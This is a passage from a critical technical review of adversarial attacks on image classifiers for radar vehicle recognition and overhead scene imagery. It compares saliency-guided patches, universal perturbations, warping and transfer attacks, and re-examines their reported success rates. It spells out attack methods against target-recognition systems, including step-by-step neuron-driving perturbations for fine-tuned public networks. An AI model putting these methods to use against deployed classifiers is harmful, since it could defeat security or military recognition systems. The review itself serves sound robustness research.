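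Du and colleagues compared their patch with the generator of Hayes and Danezis and with the U-Net and ResNet generators of Poursaeed and colleagues, all of which perturb the whole 88 by 88 image. The table gives averages over six victim networks, which classified about 96% of clean images correctly. For untargeted attacks, it shows the remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. For targeted attacks, it shows the share of images classified as the target class.

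| Method | Untargeted | Untargeted, misaligned | Untargeted, 5 images per class | Targeted | Targeted, misaligned | Targeted, 5 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the vehicle | 20.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 84.9% | 81.1% | 78.0% |
| Hayes and Danezis | 15.2% | 38.0% | 19.7% | 91.4% | 47.5% | 89.4% |
| U-Net, whole frame | 18.8% | 47.4% | 18.9% | 91.4% | 47.3% | 84.0% |
| ResNet generator, whole frame | 24.5% | 47.7% | 27.1% | 85.4% | 45.4% | 72.9% |

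The patch covers a quarter of the image and works nearly as well as the perturbations that cover all of it. Du and colleagues conclude that focusing on the target is more efficient, which is true for the area changed but not for the size of the change. In untargeted attacks, the whole-frame U-Net had almost the same average L2 norm as the patch (2.86 against 2.90) and fooled the networks slightly more often. In targeted attacks, the norms were also close (4.83 for the U-Net and 4.71 for the patch), and the U-Net's success rate was 6.5 points higher. Because the patch reaches a similar norm with a quarter of the pixels, it has to change each pixel about twice as much.

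The patch did leave the images looking more like the originals than the whole-frame U-Net did. Du and colleagues measured this with structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. In untargeted attacks, the similarity was 0.95 with the patch and 0.93 with the U-Net. In targeted attacks, it was 0.91 and 0.85.

On FUSAR-Ship, a collection of radar images of ships, the patch covered only a sixteenth of each image but reduced the average accuracy of four networks from 73.2% to 30.3%. But the test set had only 86 ships of four types, so a single ship changes a network's accuracy by more than a percentage point.

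### Misalignment and small samples

A perturbation can fail if the victim crops the image differently from the attacker. To test this, Du and colleagues cut a random 88 by 88 window out of each 128 by 128 radar image, added the perturbation to it, and put the window back. They then cut out a new random window for the classifier. The whole-frame perturbations lost much of their effect, while the patch lost less than a point in untargeted attacks and about four in targeted ones.

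The geometry of the test explains much of this difference. MSTAR vehicles sit at the center of their images, so the vehicle's center is always at least 24 pixels from every edge of a random window. A 44 by 44 patch extends 22 pixels from its own center. If the heatmap's centroid falls on the vehicle, the entire patch fits inside almost any window, though the random shift may cut off a few pixels. The whole-frame perturbation loses some of its area unless the two windows coincide, and the rest appears in a different part of the classifier's input.

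Training may matter even more than the size of the patch. Because the patch follows the vehicle, its position varied during the generator's training, while the whole-frame perturbations always stayed in the same position. When Du and colleagues enlarged their patch to 88 by 88 pixels, so that parts of it regularly fell outside the window, more than 80% of the attacked images still fooled the network. They attribute this to the misalignment in the generator's training. Randomly shifting a whole-frame perturbation during training might therefore make it similarly robust to misalignment without a saliency map.

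The *ULAN* manuscript originally claimed that the method "fundamentally prevented" misalignment. According to the published peer review, one reviewer called this overstated, and the final paper claims only to prevent misalignment as far as possible.

Radar images of military vehicles are scarce, so an attacker may have few to train on. Du and colleagues tested this case by training the generators on 50 images, five per class, instead of the full training set of 2,747. The patch and the whole-frame U-Net both became only slightly less effective, so the saliency map doesn't seem to be the reason the attack works with so few images. Du and colleagues credit the skip connections that both generators share and the similar layout of all MSTAR images. The attacker in this experiment still had the victim's gradients and a surrogate trained on many more than 50 images.

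### How much the radar background matters

Du and colleagues chose to attack the vehicle because their heatmaps were brightest there, and they conclude that the background has little relevance to the classifier's decision. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, start from the opposite view, that radar classifiers rely too heavily on clutter (the echoes from the ground around the target). In their Grad-CAM maps of MSTAR images, the salient regions lie more on the background than on the vehicle.

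Other research on MSTAR supports these findings. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) divided each image into target, shadow and clutter and calculated each region's Shapley value, which is the average change in the correct class's score when the region is added to every possible combination of the others, with noise in place of the missing regions. Clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total across eight networks, and it had a larger share than the target in four of them.

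The clutter is informative because of how the MSTAR images were collected. The ratio of target brightness to clutter brightness differs between classes but is similar in each class's training and test images, so a network can use it as a clue to the type of vehicle. When Li and colleagues randomized the clutter's brightness to remove this clue, the clutter contributed a smaller share to the networks' decisions, but large networks still used its texture.

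Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much information the background contains. A network trained and tested on MSTAR images with the central 96 by 96 pixels blacked out, leaving only a frame 16 pixels wide, was 73.3% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. A network given only the central 64 by 64 pixels reached 98.5%, and one given the whole image reached 99.1%. A model pretrained on radar images reached 79.2% from the frame alone.

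These results show that either region is enough to identify most vehicles, but not which region a network uses when both are present, because Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of input. Shaya also describes a more direct earlier experiment, in which Belloni and colleagues took a network that was 98% accurate on complete images and blacked out one region at a time. Its accuracy fell to 33% without the background clutter and to 27% without the target. The network was trained on complete images, so some of each drop may be due to the unfamiliar blacked-out area rather than the missing information. Still, the two drops are similar enough that the background probably has more than a little relevance.

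The heatmaps of Du and colleagues are compatible with these findings. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a fixed total of relevance among the pixels, so a large region can look dim even if it contributes a great deal. Klotz and colleagues saw this in an overhead image of farmland and a smaller built-up area. The network gave the two classes similar scores, but the relevance of individual pixels peaked at 0.02 for farmland and 0.18 for the built-up area. If a vehicle covers 30 by 30 pixels of an 88 by 88 radar image, the background is 7.6 times as large as the vehicle. If both regions contributed equally, the average vehicle pixel would be 7.6 times as bright in the heatmap as the average background pixel. Du and colleagues would have needed to add up the relevance within each region to know how much the background matters.

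How much the background helps a classifier also depends on whether the scene stays the same. ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection, contains radar images of 40 civilian vehicles in several kinds of terrain. When Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes and tested it on three cluttered ones, its accuracy was 22.8%. A network that saw only the vehicles reached 30.8%, so the background misled the first network in the new scenes. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) also reports better results from training on the target alone than on complete radar images, although training on the target alone did slightly worse in Shaya's standard MSTAR test.

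Zhang, Qin and colleagues designed their attack around this reliance on clutter. It warps the image instead of adding a pattern. The method divides the image into a 3 by 3 grid, places a control point at the center of each cell, and moves these points in gradient steps to raise the classifier's loss. The central point, which represents the vehicle, can move only a little, while the eight around it can move further. A smooth interpolation called a thin-plate spline then bends the whole image to follow the points. The attack is not universal, because each image gets its own warp.

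The warp fooled eight MSTAR classifiers on 78.6% of the images they had labeled correctly before the attack, compared with 74.1% for the best of eight other methods. This doesn't prove that the background was decisive, because moving the outer points also bends the image around the vehicle, and Zhang, Qin and colleagues found that raising either limit generally made the attack stronger. They didn't test the reverse, with more movement allowed at the center than at the edges. They also split the MSTAR images into training and test sets at random. Shaya avoids this because images of the same vehicle from neighboring angles are nearly identical, and a random split puts such images in both sets.

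Neither attack therefore shows where a universal perturbation on a radar image would be most effective. To test this directly, researchers could train the 44 by 44 patch of Du and colleagues separately for three positions (on the vehicle, beside it and in a corner of the image), with the same L2 norm each time. If the patch on the vehicle were clearly the most successful, the heatmap would be worth the extra computation, but if the others did almost as well, an attacker could skip it and put the patch in a fixed place.

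## The success rates reported and what they measure

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues compared their finished perturbations with two earlier methods on PatternNet: the accumulation algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and the generator of Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, which can shift pixels as well as change their values. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) and the average L2 norm on the 9,158 validation images.

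| Network | Clean accuracy | ASR, accumulation | ASR, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues | ASR, Wang and colleagues | L2 norm, accumulation | L2 norm, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues | L2 norm, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 94.92% | 73.27% | 95.40% | 95.75% | 3,349 | 4,126 | 3,375 |
| VGG19 | 94.18% | 66.35% | 93.31% | 94.74% | 3,423 | 4,247 | 3,288 |
| ResNet34 | 99.72% | 82.91% | 96.22% | 96.26% | 4,015 | 4,043 | 3,846 |
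| ResNet101 | 99.75% | 89.29% | 96.27% | 97.09% | 4,323 | 4,209 | 3,879 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their method raises the success rate and lowers the perturbation's magnitude. Compared with accumulation, its success rate is 7.8 to 28.4 percentage points higher, but its VGG16 perturbation is 0.8% larger. Compared with the generator of Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, its success rates are almost the same and its perturbations are 5% to 23% smaller.

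High accuracy on clean images did not protect the classifiers. The two ResNets made almost no mistakes before the attack, yet all three methods had higher fooling rates against them than against the VGG networks.

### How much of the lead could be chance

The lead over Zhang, Ruan and colleagues is 0.35 percentage points on VGG16 (about 32 images), 1.43 on VGG19 (about 131), 0.04 on ResNet34 (about 4) and 0.82 on ResNet101 (about 75). With 9,158 images, the 95% margin of error on a single success rate is about 0.4 points.

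Both methods attacked the same images, so it is fairer to compare them on the images where only one succeeded. On VGG19 and ResNet101, the lead is statistically significant however many such images there were. On VGG16, it is significant only if there were fewer than about 270, and there could have been up to 810. The difference of four images on ResNet34 is not evidence that either method is better.

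This calculation accounts only for the choice of test images. A second training run would produce a different perturbation with a different success rate. Wang and colleagues do not report how much the success rate varies across repeated runs, even for the four patterns they computed for VGG16.

The two success rates published for their finished ResNet34 perturbation, 96.26% and 95.96%, suggest the spread could matter. At the lower rate, their method would be 0.26 points behind that of Zhang, Ruan and colleagues.

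The large lead over accumulation is real, but the experiment may exaggerate it. Wang and colleagues don't give the settings they used for the older methods. If accumulation had only their 1,900 training images, it was at a disadvantage, because it depends heavily on sample size. The combined attack of Zhang, Ruan and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet about twice as often as accumulation when both had only 500 photographs.

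### Success at equal magnitude

The smaller magnitudes are a bigger advantage than the success rates, though it is unclear how much they affect visibility. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues point out that shifting pixels slightly can produce a large norm while the image looks almost the same to a person. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they used pixel shifts when they ran this method. If they did, comparing by L2 norm puts it at a disadvantage.

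For VGG16, they also rescaled the perturbations from all three methods to a series of common L2 norms and plotted the success rate at each. Their own perturbation generally had the highest success rate at a given norm. This is better evidence than the table, which compares a perturbation of size 3,375 with one of 4,126. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) both recommend plotting success against perturbation size, since results at a single budget can give an incomplete picture.

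The plot compares rescaled versions of patterns that were each optimized for one budget. A pattern optimized for a budget of 5 might work better than one optimized for 10 and then halved, so the methods could rank differently if a separate pattern were optimized for each size. Enlarging a pattern can also push its values past the budget. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for only one network.

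### Which images count as fooled

Researchers use at least three rules for counting a success. Suppose a classifier labels 70 of 100 clean images correctly, and a perturbation makes it mislabel 49 of those 70. Of the other 30 images, 12 keep their wrong label, 15 get a different wrong label and 3 are now labeled correctly.

| What the rate counts | Rate in the example | Rate with no perturbation |
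|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, among all images | 76% | 30% |
| Changed labels, among all images | 67% | 0% |
| Wrong labels, among images that were correct when clean | 70% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues appear to use the first rule, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the second. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues also compare against the network's own prediction on the clean image.

Recent studies often calculate the success rate only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* does this for overhead images, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) does it to separate the effect of the attack from errors that the model makes anyway. The name of a measure does not show which images it includes. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar classifiers, takes the term "fooling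 rate" from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues but counts only images that were classified correctly when clean, and then averages the rate over the classes.

For the PatternNet results, the choice of rule makes little difference. If the clean accuracies apply to the validation images, VGG16 already mislabeled about 465 of them, VGG19 about 533, and the ResNets about 25 each. Suppose that the perturbation corrected none of these errors. The success rate under the third rule is then

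$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

For VGG19, the corrected rate is 1 − 5.26/94.18, or 94.4%, compared with the published 94.74%. The rate for VGG16 falls by 0.2 points, and the rates for the ResNets barely change. The correction is larger for weaker attacks. It lowers the rate for accumulation on VGG19 from 66.35% to 64.3%, which slightly widens the gap between the two methods.

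How success is counted matters more on ImageNet, because the classifiers make more mistakes. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues attacked four classifiers that were 69.78% to 78.31% accurate, so counting every misclassified image as a success would give a rate of 22% to 30% with no attack.

None of these rules weights errors by how serious they are. In one example from Wang and colleagues, VGG16 labels an airplane as a storage tank, which counts the same as a mix-up between dense and sparse housing.

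### Attack selectivity

Classifiers assign most attacked images to a few of the wrong classes, a tendency called attack selectivity. Chen and colleagues first reported it for overhead images in 2019, using perturbations computed separately for each image, and returned to it in *Attack Selectivity of Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification* (2020).

In their 2019 study, Chen and colleagues mapped the last-layer features of a ResNet50 trained on UC Merced into a low-dimensional space, where similar images lie close together. In the examples they show, the wrong labels came from the five classes nearest to the correct one. They suggest that this happens because a small perturbation can only move an image a short way, so the image ends up in a neighboring class. The evidence is limited because such maps distort distances between clusters. They also found that "beach"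 was the most common wrong label, which their explanation covers only if beaches are close to many other classes.

Universal perturbations send images from most classes to the same few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found this in ordinary photographs. They drew an arrow from each class to the label GoogLeNet gave most of its images when they were perturbed. The arrows formed separate groups, and within each group most pointed to one "dominant label". They suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

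Wang and colleagues found that VGG19 assigned over 88% of the perturbed PatternNet validation images to three of the 38 classes, compared with about 8% if the labels were spread evenly. They also report that "certain classes" received more than 80% of the images on VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet34, and more than 89% on ResNet101. They call this equivalent to a targeted attack. The comparison fits best if a single class received most of the images, but the wording doesn't make clear whether one did. Unlike in a targeted attack, the attacker also doesn't choose the class in advance.

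A linear classifier shows why one fixed pattern would have this effect. Its score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so adding $v$ gives

$$s_c(x+v) = w_c^\top x + w_c^\top v$$

The second term doesn't depend on the image. The pattern therefore changes the score of each class by the same amount in every image. Suppose that it changes the scores for runway, forest and harbor by −1, 0 and +7:

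| Image | Clean scores (runway, forest, harbor) | Scores after the attack | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 10, 6, 5 | 9, 6, 12 | harbor |
| Forest | 4, 9, 5 | 3, 9, 12 | harbor |
| Harbor | 3, 4, 9 | 2, 4, 16 | harbor |

The classifier now labels both of the other images "harbor", and the harbor image keeps its correct label with a bigger lead than before. With a linear classifier, the perturbation can never change the label of a correctly classified image from the class whose score it raises most, because that class's lead over every other class can only grow.

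The dominant features that Zhang, Benz and colleagues found in universal perturbations would have a similar effect in deep networks, even though these networks are not linear. Per-image perturbations lack such features, which would explain why they tend to change the predicted class to one resembling the original.

*FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) provides more direct evidence. It computed universal perturbations for nine ImageNet networks by making the last-layer features of perturbed images as different as possible from those of the clean images. Although this objective does not name a target class, VGG19 assigned a single label out of 1,000 to 93.45% of the perturbed photographs. The share was lower on some networks, including ResNet50 (51.24%) and AlexNet (35.18%). For all nine networks, the most common label was the one that the network gave to the perturbation alone.

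For VGG16, this label was "brain coral". When Ye and colleagues computed targeted perturbations for the same network, brain coral was also the easiest target, with a success rate of 93.73%, compared with 72.67% to 83.67% for ten randomly chosen classes. The untargeted attack had apparently converged on the easiest class without being given a target. These results also show that strong selectivity is not limited to overhead images.

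The two kinds of selectivity can occur together. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* attacked UC Merced classifiers by adding artificial fog, optimized separately for each image. ResNet50 tended to label the foggy images as golf courses and DenseNet201 as rivers, but every network labeled most chaparral images as forest. The fog makes up 60% of every attacked image, so the perturbations may be similar enough to act partly like a universal one.

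On radar images of vehicles, the wrong label an adversarial image receives seems to depend more on the type of vehicle than on the network. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, most adversarial images of the D7 bulldozer received one of the same three wrong labels across different attacks and networks.

### The ceiling that selectivity creates

Selectivity also limits how high the success rate of a universal perturbation can go. If every image receives the same label, the images that really belong to that class are still correct. The number 9,158 is exactly 38 × 241, so the validation set probably contains 241 images of each class. The success rate would then be

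$$\frac{37}{38} = 97.37\%$$

The attack on ResNet101 had a success rate of 97.09%, only 0.28 points below the 97.37% error rate expected from random guessing among 38 equal classes. The model still labeled about 266 images correctly, but 241 of those could come from a single class that it favored under attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends checking that a very strong perturbation reduces accuracy to the level of random guessing, which is 2.63% here. ResNet101's accuracy was already down to 2.91% with a perturbation budget of 10.

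The better methods had success rates so close to the maximum that the differences between them were bound to be small. The gap to the maximum was still 1.6 points on VGG16 and 2.6 points on VGG19.

*Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested a universal perturbation with a budget of 8 on a ResNet-18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It lowered the accuracy for every class except the favored one, "bird". Computing a separate perturbation for each class reduced the accuracy for all ten to around 10% or less. An attacker couldn't normally use these perturbations, because choosing the right one requires knowing the image's class. But the experiment shows that the bird images were not especially robust, and that their accuracy didn't fall under the universal perturbation because it had to work on all classes at once.

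The ceiling on the success rate is 90% for ten equal classes and 99.9% for 1,000. The highest rates that Zhang, Ruan and colleagues report are 90.09% on CIFAR-10 and 99.24% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 rate is nine points lower, but the attack may have defeated the classifier almost completely in both cases. Attacks on deep networks can exceed the ceiling because the networks can mislabel images of the favored class too, and the CIFAR-10 result is slightly above it.

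Per-image attacks do not have this limit. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, projected gradient descent fooled eight UC Merced classifiers on an average of 99.77% of the images they had labeled correctly.

### When two studies can be compared

Two studies of the same attack on the same architecture can disagree completely. Chen and colleagues and *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* both used the fast gradient sign method against ResNet50:

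| Dataset | Success rate, Chen and colleagues | Success rate, *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* |
|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | 86.3% | 43.64% |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | 14.3% | 73.28% |

The two studies even rank the datasets in opposite orders. One possible reason is the confidence threshold that Chen and colleagues set. They also attacked the classifier's training images along with other images, and their classifiers were less accurate on clean test images, at 78.52% on UC Merced compared with 91.67% in the later study. Without knowing their perturbation budget, we cannot tell how much each difference contributed.

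Success rates for universal perturbations are comparable only if the perturbation budgets match, in the same norm and on the same pixel scale, and the images are the same size. The number and balance of the classes also limit how high the rate can go. For example, the near-perfect targeted rates on EuroSAT come from small images, ten classes and a budget of 15, and they count images that are classified as a chosen label. They therefore can't show whether that attack is stronger or weaker than the one that reached 97.09% on PatternNet.

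For a fair comparison of success rates, the classifiers should have similar clean accuracy, preferably the same architecture and training, and be tested on the same images. Using the same test images is harder with PatternNet because it has no predefined split into training and test sets, as *Current Trends in Deep Learning for Earth Observation* (2022) notes. Each team has to make its own split unless an earlier team has published its lists of training and test images.

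The number of images used to compute the perturbation matters more for some methods than for others. When Ye and colleagues cut their sample from 50 images per class to one, the success rate fell by less than one percentage point on all six networks they tested. Accumulation needs many more images. A comparison should therefore use the same sample for both methods or report results for several sample sizes.

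Finally, the studies must count successes by the same rule. If authors published three labels for every test image (the true label, the classifier's prediction on the clean image and its prediction under attack), readers could calculate the success rate under any of the three rules and see which classes the classifier wrongly predicted.

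## Whether the perturbation works on models it was not made for

An outsider rarely has the weights of the classifier they want to fool. A universal perturbation that works only on the network it was computed for therefore threatens only operators whose weights have leaked or are public.

### Two meanings of "universal"

In this field, "universal" can mean that an attack works on many images or that it works on many models, and neither property implies the other. A fixed pattern might fool VGG16 on 95% of tiles but have no effect on ResNet101. A perturbation fitted to a single harbor image might fool ten networks on that image but do nothing when added to a forest image.

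Wang and colleagues describe the work of Xu and Ghamisi accurately, as a test of adversarial examples across models.

### Transfer between four PatternNet classifiers

Wang and colleagues tested their perturbations for both properties. They used the finished perturbation for each of their four classifiers to attack the other three. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Network attacked | Pattern from VGG16 | Pattern from VGG19 | Pattern from ResNet34 | Pattern from ResNet101 |
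|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 95.75% | 93.46% | 76.10% | 84.22% |
| VGG19 | 92.78% | 94.74% | 72.30% | 81.67% |
| ResNet34 | 85.93% | 88.03% | 96.26% | 91.13% |
| ResNet101 | 86.76% | 84.23% | 86.31% | 97.09% |

The fooling rates across the twelve transfers average 85.2%, about 11 points below the white-box average. Each pattern transferred best to the other network in its family. VGG16 and VGG19 differ by only three layers, and their patterns are almost interchangeable. Patterns from the VGG networks fooled the ResNets on 86.2% of images on average, while patterns from the ResNets fooled the VGG networks on 78.6%.

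The lowest rate was 72.30%, from ResNet34 to VGG19. This is higher than the 66.35% that the accumulation algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached with full access to VGG19, though the ResNet34 pattern was somewhat larger.

The saliency adjustment had almost no effect on transfer. It lowered seven of the twelve rates and raised five, with no change larger than 0.81 points, and the average fell by 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues see this as a benefit because the adjusted patterns are smaller.

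The conditions favored the attacker because all four classifiers were trained on the same 38 classes from the same image collection, and the attacker computed the patterns on images from that collection too. An outsider might not know which classes the target classifier uses. Wang and colleagues report no transfer results for the two older methods or for random noise of the same strength, so the table can't show whether the encoder-decoder network improves transfer.

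They don't report which labels the transferred patterns produce either. If a universal perturbation works by adding features of some class, two networks that recognize the same features should assign the images to the same wrong class. A pattern that merely disrupts the image would be more likely to produce different wrong labels on different networks. The existing predictions would be enough to check this.

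### How Mixup-Attack works

Xu and Ghamisi designed their attack to transfer between models. They observe that the early layers of different networks respond to an image in similar ways, and show this for the first pooling layers of AlexNet, ResNet18 and DenseNet121. An attack on the surrogate's final scores can exploit quirks of that model, so they target the early layers, where most networks might share a weakness.

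The attack needs something to push the early features toward. Xu and Ghamisi use a virtual image that belongs to no single class, made from ten training images $x_1, \dots, x_{10}$ of different classes:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i$$

This version is called Mixup-Attack. A variant, Mixcut-Attack, makes its virtual image by stacking ten horizontal strips, one from each image, each 60 pixels high for a 600 by 600 AID tile. Averaging ten unrelated images removes most of the contrast, while the strips keep the full contrast and texture of the originals.

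Let $f(x)$ be the output of the surrogate's first pooling layer, with one value for each row $r$, column $c$ and channel $k$. The mix loss compares these values for the attacked image with those for the virtual image:

$$L_{\text{mix}} = -\sum_{r,c,k} f(x)^{(r,c,k)} \log \frac{f(x)^{(r,c,k)}}{f(\tilde{x})^{(r,c,k)}}$$

Without the minus sign, the sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose a layer has only two outputs, 0.8 and 0.2 for the attacked image and 0.5 and 0.5 for the virtual one. The divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. If the attack shifts the attacked image's outputs to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence falls to 0.02 and $L_{\text{mix}}$ rises from −0.19 to −0.02. Maximizing $L_{\text{mix}}$ therefore makes the early features of the two images more alike.

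This loss ignores the surrogate's prediction, so the attack adds the cross-entropy for the correct label $y$:

$$L = L_{\text{mix}} + \beta L_{\text{ce}}$$

Xu and Ghamisi chose the weight $\beta$ by experiment, setting it to 0.0005 for Mixup-Attack and 0.005 for Mixcut-Attack. Mixup-Attack did better with a small weight, while Mixcut-Attack improved as the weight grew and then leveled off above 0.005.

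The attack also uses momentum, meaning that each step follows the sum of all the gradients so far:

$$g_{t+1} = g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1} \qquad\qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left(x_t + \alpha \frac{g_{t+1}}{\|g_{t+1}\|_\infty}\right)$$

Dividing by the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) gives every gradient the same weight in the sum. A pixel's contributions add up if its gradient always has the same sign and mostly cancel if the sign keeps changing. Momentum is meant to steady the update's direction.

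Xu and Ghamisi take five steps with $\alpha = 1$. Because of the division by the L-infinity norm, only the most affected pixel value moves by the full 1 in each step. Their printed algorithm clips the image to valid values but doesn't project the perturbation onto a budget, so a pixel value can change by at most 5. The paper doesn't give the pixel scale, so this limit can't be compared with the budget of 10 that Wang and colleagues used.

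### The results on AID

Xu and Ghamisi trained their networks on half of AID and attacked the other half. The table shows the results with ResNet18 as the surrogate, next to those of the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM). The success rates count every wrong label, so the table also gives each victim's error rate on clean images.

| Victim | Errors on clean images | I-FGSM | Mixup-Attack | Mixcut-Attack |
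|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (white-box) | 5.24% | 99.98% | 94.50% | 99.98% |
| AlexNet | 10.26% | 47.80% | 81.70% | 81.74% |
| VGG16 | 10.00% | 71.18% | 75.60% | 86.54% |
| Inception-v3 | 7.02% | 56.40% | 77.00% | 76.52% |
| ResNet101 | 7.08% | 69.02% | 92.08% | 90.26% |
| DenseNet121 | 4.50% | 75.92% | 84.86% | 89.84% |
| DenseNet201 | 3.70% | 71.64% | 81.64% | 90.40% |
| RegNetX-400MF | 5.62% | 56.06% | 76.34% | 80.82% |
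| RegNetX-16GF | 4.16% | 60.48% | 87.04% | 86.66% |

I-FGSM has an average success rate of 63.6% on the eight unseen victim models, compared with 82.0% for Mixup-Attack and 85.3% for Mixcut-Attack. Mixup-Attack is weaker than I-FGSM on the surrogate. Xu and Ghamisi suggest that it transfers better but has less white-box success because the mix loss doesn't directly push the network toward a wrong label.

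Mixup-Attack and Mixcut-Attack are reported to beat the older methods by a large margin in every black-box test, but some of the margins are small. With AlexNet as the surrogate and DenseNet121 as the victim, Mixup-Attack fooled the victim on 47.18% of AID images, compared with 45.80% for the older I-FGSM. Patterns made with RegNetX-400MF as the surrogate transferred less well than those made with ResNet18, and Mixcut-Attack fooled Inception-v3 on only 56.62% of images.

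To find out which parts of the attack matter, Xu and Ghamisi added them one at a time and measured transfer from ResNet18 to Inception-v3:

| Parts of the attack | Mixup, UC Merced | Mixup, AID | Mixcut, UC Merced | Mixcut, AID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 31.71% | 56.40% | 31.71% | 56.40% |
| With the mix loss | 64.57% | 64.54% | 43.05% | 61.28% |
| With the mix loss and momentum | 70.86% | 77.00% | 64.29% | 76.52% |

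The mix loss is the paper's central idea, but momentum raised the success rate more in three of the four columns. For Mixcut-Attack on AID, the mix loss added 4.9 points and momentum added 15.2. The top row has exactly the same success rates as I-FGSM, so part of the lead over I-FGSM comes from momentum, a standard technique that I-FGSM lacks. The paper does not report an experiment using cross-entropy with momentum and no mix loss.

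A later study suggests that this combination would have been a strong competitor. *Distillation-Based Cross-Model Transferable Adversarial Attack for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2025) attacked thirteen AID classifiers using a ResNet50 surrogate. Projected gradient descent fooled them on 36.3% of images on average, and an iterative attack with momentum on 57.3%.

### The UAE-RS dataset

Xu and Ghamisi published their adversarial images as a dataset, UAE-RS, intended as a benchmark for defenses. For scene classification, it contains 1,050 UC Merced and 5,000 AID images attacked with Mixcut-Attack on ResNet18. A smaller part is for semantic segmentation.

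The 16 classifiers tested were 88.30% to 96.30% accurate on clean AID images. On the adversarial versions, the 15 networks other than ResNet18 were 6.20% to 23.48% accurate, with ResNet50 the lowest and Inception-v3 the highest. The adversarial UC Merced images were less effective, and the same 15 networks classified 17.14% to 40.76% of them correctly.

Xu and Ghamisi conclude that deeper networks generally resist these attacks better, but the evidence is mixed. On AID, ResNet101 was more accurate under attack than ResNet50 (9.74% against 6.20%), while the accuracy of the three DenseNets fell slightly with depth, from 10.16% to 9.60%.

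### A new perturbation for every image

Xu and Ghamisi's published algorithm takes one clean image, its correct label and a virtual image. Starting from the clean image, it computes five gradients at successive versions of that image and returns one adversarial image. No step averages over several images, so the perturbation for a harbor tile differs from the one for a forest tile. Different tiles can share only the virtual image.

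Attacking the 5,000 AID images this way takes 25,000 gradient computations. With a finished pattern from Wang and colleagues, it would take none.

Xu and Ghamisi don't report what happens when one tile's perturbation is added to another tile. It would probably work poorly. A perturbation that makes a harbor's early features resemble those of the virtual image has to weaken the edges of the piers, and a forest tile doesn't have those edges. An attacker could instead average the loss over a batch of tiles and update one shared pattern, as gradient methods for universal perturbations do, but that would be a different attack from the one they tested.

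### One pattern from a public network

Bai and colleagues (2025) combined both kinds of universality by computing one fixed pattern and testing it on classifiers it was not made for. In their scenario, the attacker has no overhead images and doesn't know the victim's classes. The attacker knows only which public network, trained on ImageNet photographs, the victim's developers started from.

The developers freeze most of this network and retrain only the end of it. For the ResNets, they retrain just the last layer, which turns the outputs of the neurons below it into class scores. The attack makes one or more of these neurons respond far too strongly to every image. The version for a single neuron works as follows:

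1. Choose a neuron at random and measure the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its output $\phi$ on ImageNet photographs.
2. Set a target value of $t = \mu + 10\sigma$.
3. Add the current pattern $\delta$ to ten photographs and calculate the average of $(t - \phi(x+\delta))^2$.
4. Adjust $\delta$ to reduce this average, clip it to a budget of 16 gray levels, and continue with the next ten photographs.

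Bai and colleagues made ten passes through 5,000 photographs. For one ResNet50 neuron, the target output was 2.199, about nine times the mean of 0.247.

The victim's frozen layers are identical to the public network's, so the neuron also responds too strongly in the victim. Suppose the last layer gives this neuron a weight of −3 for "harbor" and 4 for "forest". Raising its output by 1.95 lowers the harbor score by 5.9 and raises the forest score by 7.8, whatever the image shows. The attacker neither chooses nor knows these weights, so they can't predict which wrong label will result.

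The target value has a large effect. A ResNet50 victim was still 86.48% accurate when the target equaled the neuron's mean. Its accuracy was 58.19% with a target one standard deviation above the mean, 27.81% with two, and 5.33% with ten. (The paper labels the target that gave 27.81% as five standard deviations, but the value it lists corresponds to two.) Much higher targets worked less well, although Bai and colleagues also changed the step size and the number of passes for those.

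#### Choosing twelve neurons

The stronger version drives twelve neurons at once. It starts from one neuron and keeps adding the neuron $\phi$ that shares the most information with the set $\Omega$ chosen so far:

$$I(\Omega;\phi) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\det(\Sigma_\Omega)\det(\Sigma_\phi)}{\det(\Sigma_{\Omega\cup\{\phi\}})}$$

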